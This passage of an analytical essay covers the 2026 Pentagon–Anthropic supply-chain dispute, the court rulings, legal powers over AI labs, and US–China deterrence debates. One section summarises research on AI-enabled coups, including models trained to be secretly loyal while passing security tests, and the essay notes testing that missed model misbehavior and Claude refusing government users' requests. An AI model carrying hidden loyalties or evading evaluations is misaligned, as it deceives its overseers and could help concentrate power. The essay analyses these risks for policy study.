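Officials also worried that officers might disagree with the company during an operation about what "mass surveillance" meant, since the term is vague. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the military would have to call them for permission to make an exception. If drones were approaching a ship, a phone call could take too long. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation.

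Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer addresses much of the complaint about a veto, because the military could use another company's model however it liked. The offer is less persuasive if no other model is as good, or if contractors have already built Claude into their software.

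### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new terms. If it refused, he said he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

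The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the supply-chain label and announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails. The Treasury and several other agencies began cutting off Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

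Hegseth made the formal decisions on March 3, under two laws:

- **Section 3252 of Title 10**, which dates from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert such a system.
- **Section 4713 of Title 41**, part of a 2018 law, gives agencies a similar power. It covers the risk that any person may sabotage or manipulate a product.

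Anthropic (2026) challenged the two labels in separate courts because the labels rest on different statutes. Challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | California district court | The judge temporarily blocked Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 label |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 label during the case |
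| August 27 | California district court | The judge ruled the orders and the section 3252 label unlawful |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | The three judges upheld the section 4713 label, 2–1 |
| October 13 | D.C. Circuit | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

### Why the courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle. The government later backed away from that claim, since Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are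 hard to inspect. The only remaining justification was a lack of trust, which Michael blamed partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government's behavior also undermined its case. Hegseth had threatened to use a law meant for essential suppliers against a company he later called a danger. The day after the formal decision, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

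Lin found that the Pentagon had also skipped safeguards in the 2010 law and its own rules. The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to assess the risk, but Michael did it while negotiating the contract. Hegseth was supposed to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he sent committees six identical letters that discussed none, and Congress did not ask for more. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth's wider boycott.

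Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, found that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation, and that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to respond. Katsas wrote that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

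Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two laws. A supplier that trains a model to refuse certain requests might be manipulating it in a loose sense without being an adversary or a saboteur. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, and argues that Congress had other threats in mind. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition.

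The courts also saw the facts differently. The refusals Lin discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

Lin's ruling is more convincing on the boycott, which the government barely defended. The D.C. Circuit faced the narrower question of whether the military must keep relying on a supplier it distrusts. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but tests can miss hidden behavior, and Anthropic's own tests missed serious misbehavior in 2026. At oral argument, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But other labs' models have the same problem, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

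### Where the dispute stands

Both rulings can stand because they concern different orders. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and may stop contractors from using it in defense work. Lin's ruling covers the wider boycott and the ban at other agencies, but it does not require anyone to buy Claude.

Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that the September decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA, a tech industry group, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit's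 Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

The courts did restrain the government, but Anthropic got its first protection 27 days after Trump's order. That is fast for a lawsuit, but by then more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the orders could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they took full effect, and a smaller lab might have given in.

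Judges are also reluctant to intervene during a war. In April the D.C. Circuit weighed the military's needs in an active conflict against what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Supply-chain law can bar some lawsuits when officials keep their reasons secret, although Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around that rule. At a hearing in California, the government's lawyer would not say whether canceling a contract purely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional.

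### What the law would let officials do

A supply-chain label only keeps a company's products out of government work. Other laws go further, but no existing law gives officials all the powers a national AI project would need.

| Legal power | Compel access to a model? | Block a release? | Transfer ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority order | Possibly, if the lab already sells it | No | No |
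| Supply-chain exclusion | No | Only within government work | No |
| Export controls | No | Yes, for foreign users | No |
| Emergency economic powers | No | Only for foreign dealings | Only foreign-owned property, during hostilities |
| New act of Congress | Yes | Yes, within First Amendment limits | Yes, with compensation |
| President without a statute | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |

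The Defense Production Act comes closest to compelling access, because willfully refusing a priority order is a crime. But the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject such an order if it does not supply what was ordered or if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale.

If Hegseth had carried out his threat and ordered Claude Gov without the two limits, the government could have argued that this was the product Anthropic already sold, since the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could have replied that the limits were part of its regular terms. It would have had a better argument if the Pentagon had instead wanted a model retrained to refuse fewer requests, because it did not sell such a model.

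The DPA's main powers are also temporary. Congress had set them to expire on September 30, 2025, so using them after that date requires another extension. Hegseth could carry out his threat only if they were still available. The original 1950 act also let the president requisition property, but that power ended in 1953.

Export controls can keep a model from foreigners and, as Fable 5 showed, sometimes from Americans too, but they cannot make a lab hand anything over. Similarly, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in which a foreign country or its citizens have an interest, such as a lab's sales to a Chinese company. The act exempts information and informational materials, and in 2020 judges relied partly on that exemption to stop President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A lab could argue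 that a chatbot's answers are also exempt.

### Taking a company

The Fifth Amendment does not prohibit the government from taking over a private company, but requires it to pay just compensation, which is usually the company's market value. At a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would cost roughly as much as the Pentagon spends in a year, and Congress would have to provide the money.

Taking only the model weights might also require payment. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. But it found no taking where a company had handed over data knowing the government might use or disclose it. Congress might therefore pay much less for access to weights if it made that access a condition of a license.

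Huddleston and DeHaven cite the legal scholar Ilya Somin, who argues that Senator Sanders's 50 percent stock tax would be an unconstitutional confiscation, even if Congress called it a tax. But Congress has very broad power to tax, and a court would have to decide whether that power extends to taking half of a company's shares. Huddleston and DeHaven also point out that the Trump administration has acquired its stakes in companies without clear government-wide authority from Congress.

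A president who tried to seize a lab without authorization from Congress would face the precedent of the 1952 steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not. Justice Hugo Black wrote that such an order had to be authorized by an act of Congress or by the Constitution.

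Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has been more influential. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when the action went against Congress's will. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize companies in labor disputes and decided against it, so Truman's power was at its weakest.

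The Selective Service Act of 1948 could complicate a similar case about AI. It lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, provided the government pays for its use. Congress had factories in mind, and a court would have to decide whether the law also covers a data center and the model running in it.

The steel case offers less protection to a company that only loses government business. Anthropic argued that Trump had no authority to make every agency stop using Claude, and Lin rejected that claim, though the company won on free speech.

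Free speech rights could also limit orders about what a model says. Huddleston and DeHaven argue that the people who design an AI model have a right to express themselves through it. On that view, an order to change a chatbot's political answers would be much harder to defend in court than an order to stop it from explaining how to make a pathogen.

### When leaders no longer need people

Legal limits work only if people enforce them. In August 1991, a coup attempt by Soviet hard-liners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove the protection such refusals provide, and describes three ways this might happen.

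A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. If a coup needed 5,000 soldiers and one in ten refused to take part, the plotters would face 500 refusals, and somebody would probably warn the public. But 5,000 copies of the same model would probably all refuse or all obey, depending on how their developer had trained them.

The people in charge of an AI project could train a model to be secretly loyal to them while appearing to serve everyone. The model might pass its security tests and help build the same loyalty into its successors, one of which could eventually run military equipment.

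A few people might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than any human at hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design. They could use it to gain power gradually, before anyone outside the group understood what they could do.

The argument applies to company heads as well as officials, since a chief executive may control how a model is trained and who sees it first. Chief executives don't command an army, though, and a president, who does, depends on other people to build the AI. A single national project could give the same people both military power and control of the AI, which is a serious objection to the project that Aschenbrenner predicted.

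Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to write and enforce rules against using their models to seize power, check models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several institutions. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

The first route is not yet open because armies and government departments still depend on people. The second can begin without robots, as long as a developer can hide something in a model that others will later trust. It would make sense to start auditing models for this before the military relies more on AI.

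Anthropic's two limits cover the uses that would most reduce a leader's need for other people's cooperation. A leader can use mass surveillance to find opponents without informers, and autonomous weapons to attack without soldiers. A private company is not a reliable check either. A lab that could secretly make a military model refuse orders could also make it follow the lab's orders. Limits in a contract are safer because both sides can read them.

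### Who should decide about war?

Hegseth said that the commander in chief and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

This is a serious democratic argument, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. Executives may know a great deal about their models and little about the threats the country faces. They also have commercial interests. A lab with large sales in Asia, for example, might refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan. If every important supplier set its own conditions, elections would have less influence over how the country fights.

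The argument is stronger when the military has fewer suppliers to choose from. One lab's refusal is an inconvenience if five labs sell similar models, but it could determine national policy if only that lab has a model that can stop a major cyberattack. The Cairo Review expects the government to become less willing to accept a supplier's limits on a model as that model becomes indispensable. In February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, so by his own account Anthropic's model was not indispensable.

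Authority over the armed forces does not include authority over everyone who might sell to them. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions but did not want to supply Claude for two purposes. In peacetime, Americans are generally free to turn down the government's business, and a democracy can respect that choice without letting a company make military decisions.

The president shares authority over the military with Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war and make rules for the armed forces. Allowing "all lawful uses" defers much less to democratic decisions when Congress has not decided how the military may use AI for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Congress could prohibit those uses, permit them under conditions, or leave the decision to the Pentagon. A lab that disliked the result could then decline to sell, and the military could look for another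 supplier.

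## How China and other states would respond

Supporters of a national AI project want it mainly to keep the United States ahead of China, so its value depends partly on how China would respond. China might stop trying to catch up, start a crash program of its own, or try to steal from or sabotage the American project.

### The case for a secure lead

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that superintelligence could give whoever controlled it an unmatched strategic advantage, and that the private labs trying to build it are vulnerable to espionage and sabotage. It says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all of these labs. If so, the United States is paying for research that China also receives, and better security would widen the American lead even if the research went no faster.

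Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 predicted a government project, also thought that once China could see it was going to lose, it would accept a deal to stop racing and share in some of the benefits. For this to work, the US lead would have to be large, obvious and hard to steal, and China would have to trust the United States to keep its word after winning.

### How China steers its companies

China has no publicly known Manhattan Project for AI, and the Cairo Review describes its approach as "state steering". Officials can influence a private lab by allocating computing power, reviewing its data practices, arranging partnerships with state-owned companies or telling its managers what they want. The state also buys computing services and sets technical standards.

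Some of these controls are stricter than anything in American law. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must usually pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. Under a 2024 technical standard, the model should refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions. But the 2023 rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do little to control what a lab builds for its own use.

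The Chinese state also sometimes takes small stakes in companies. In 2021 a government-backed fund bought 1 percent of a major Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

Beijing could seize a lab more easily than Washington could, but it has less need to, and a seizure might drive away the researchers who make the lab valuable. The Cairo Review lists several events that could persuade Beijing to seize one anyway, including a war over Taiwan and a lab that became indispensable but resisted guidance. Perhaps the most important would be evidence that American labs had crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. Beijing could interpret an American national project as such evidence.

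China and the United States already tend to see each other's AI policy as military. Chinese analysts point to the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA, while American analysts often treat Chinese labs as effectively nationalized. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in China's military industry, but a US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. The evidence is hard to interpret because an army can download an open-weight model without help from the lab that made it.

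*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If this is right, an American crash program intended to win a race with China could prompt China to start racing. A RAND study compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may speed up because it fears what would happen if only the other did.

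### A small gap in models and a large one in chips

The American lead in computing power, which Parrack estimated at ninefold, is also visible at individual sites. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

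The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney, 2025) put China about six months behind, and Parrack's 2026 estimate was similar. A secret project with no public customers would stop Chinese labs from distilling its models, but it would also lose the revenue those customers would bring.

A six-month lead could matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly. If the abilities of AI models doubled every year, a country six months ahead would have models about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If they doubled every month, its models would be 64 times as capable.

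The rivalry is real, but China lacks the chips to match a pooled American project soon. Stealing the project's results or disrupting its work would take fewer resources than trying to match it.

### Why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a Manhattan Project

The best-known warning about sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research organization; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that supporters of a national project assume rivals would accept either permanent American dominance or the risk of a disaster if the United States lost control of its AI. A nuclear power would have strong reasons to prevent both.

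A project would also be difficult to hide, because its data centers would use so much power and give off so much heat that the government could not easily put them underground. Hendrycks told Lawfare that neither country could assume it would have a substantial lead, which makes a plan to race ahead less reliable.

In "The Manhattan Trap", a paper described in the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman similarly argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. The more decisive a country expects superintelligence to be, the more it wants to develop it first, but the more reason its rivals have to attack before it succeeds.

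Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the great powers instead deter one another from trying to dominate through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each country would threaten to disable any rival project that endangered its survival, beginning with mild measures and escalating if the rival carried on:

1. spying on the project
2. covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run
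3. open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply
4. physical attacks on data centers
5. attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI

The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion," in which many AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to react. Governments would discuss which projects they considered intolerable and eventually inspect one another's data centers. *Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests building data centers away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. If the arrangement held, the powers might later agree to develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision.

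Under the strategy, the US government would still track advanced chips, help keep model weights away from terrorists and support chip factories at home. But it would have to leave American AI projects somewhat exposed to attack, because a country that made its data centers invulnerable would look as if it were preparing to dominate. This is hard to reconcile with RAND's highest security level, since isolating a network makes it harder for both terrorists and foreign governments to reach. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles.

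### Would threats of sabotage work?

Critics doubt that countries would know when to act. AI research becomes automated gradually, and each step may look too small to justify an attack, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that a country might miss a real breakthrough, or might attack because of a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. American generals have suggested that a severe enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how severe it would have to be.

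Sabotage might also achieve too little. David Abecassis notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that a developer can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, spying, cyberattacks and even military strikes slowed AI development but never stopped it. A government that believed world dominance was at stake might accept the delay.

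An attack might also start a much larger war. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if Washington expected them to make that choice, the threat of an attack would not deter it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple formula to show how an AI race differs from a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, *D* the damage the attacker suffers if it does not, and *I* the cost of acting. A first strike is worthwhile only if the attacker values success at more than

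*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π.

Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. If a strike has a 90 percent chance of disarming the enemy, success has to be worth only about 12 for striking to be better than waiting. If the chance is 10 percent, success has to be worth 910. Weapons that survive an attack therefore make waiting much more attractive than striking.

In the paper's model of an AI race, the loser has no way to retaliate. The winner either dominates the loser or, if it fails to control its AI, causes a disaster for both countries, so waiting is no longer safe. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their plan does not rely on retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear program before Iran had a bomb.

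These criticisms weaken the claim that MAIM would keep the peace more than they weaken the warning that a national project could provoke attacks. A frightened country might attack whether or not deterrence was stable. But if sabotage can only delay a project, a determined government might build one anyway and accept the attacks.

All of this assumes that superintelligence would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even from a superintelligent attacker. If he is right, China would have less reason to fear an American lead, which would also be less valuable to the United States.

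Some analysts would rather lower the stakes than threaten sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors building resilience, so that a country could withstand a rival's breakthrough without going to war over it. The government could do much of this, such as protecting networks, without directing a lab.

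### Do American restrictions help Chinese models?

The Cairo Review predicts that interventions like the Fable 5 order will push governments, companies and developers outside the United States toward Chinese open-weight models, because Washington cannot switch off a model that runs on a customer's own servers.

American companies are adopting Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the trend, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

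But the reasons they gave were that Chinese models are cheap, easy to customize and work well, which would apply even if the government had never restricted an American model. The report also covers companies in the United States, whereas the Cairo Review's prediction is mostly about users abroad. The report is therefore good evidence of adoption, but not of how American restrictions affect it. Better evidence would compare foreign customers' choices before and after the Fable 5 order, allowing for changes in price and quality.

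The prediction is still plausible. A Canadian company that lost access to Fable 5 had a good reason to keep a backup, though the backup could be an American or European open-weight model. The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American open models. A secret national project would not help build up open models, and China could use American open models too.

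### A project shared with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) explores a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western companies. The allies would include Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several European countries. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the costs under American leadership. China would not take part because the risk of espionage would be too high.

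The partners would first order the next generation of AI chips in advance and use them to train one frontier model at a secure site in the United States. If that went well, they would build a larger cluster for each new generation. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, or even only, to the partnership. Private labs could join it, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models under license. Congress would not have to ban private labs from developing frontier models, but a lab outside the partnership might be unable to get the chips it needed to do so.

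Belfield ranks this plan against a private project and a national one, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are Belfield's own judgments, meant to contribute to a debate rather than settle it. A national project ranks first only on security, and it ranks last on the three qualities that most affect other countries and the risk of abuse.

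The allied plan's main advantage abroad is that it would make a surprise American attack harder to prepare, because the president would have to hide it from several governments and companies or persuade them to help. The partners could also show China some of their risk assessments and test results without giving away the models.

Allies have something to offer in return for a place in the project. The Dutch company ASML makes essential chipmaking machines, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. If Washington excluded them, allies could in theory withhold these machines and chips or start a rival project. Belfield doubts they would, partly because East Asian countries depend on the United States for their defense.

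The plan's claim to legitimacy is weaker than the rankings suggest. Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or leave but would probably have no vote. Once the partnership controlled the supply of the best chips, a partner that left could lose access to them. Adding partners would also give more people access to secrets.

The partnership might not reassure China either. It would unite most of the world's chip supply behind an American-led project and keep the best chips from China, so China could see it as more threatening than a project run by the US alone.

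Cost-sharing matters less than it did in 2024, when Belfield expected frontier AI to become too expensive for almost any company, because private investment has so far kept up. Speed is a bigger problem. The F-35 program is notorious for delays and cost overruns, and Belfield thinks the new institutions could take years or decades to build, while the American lead in models is only a few months.
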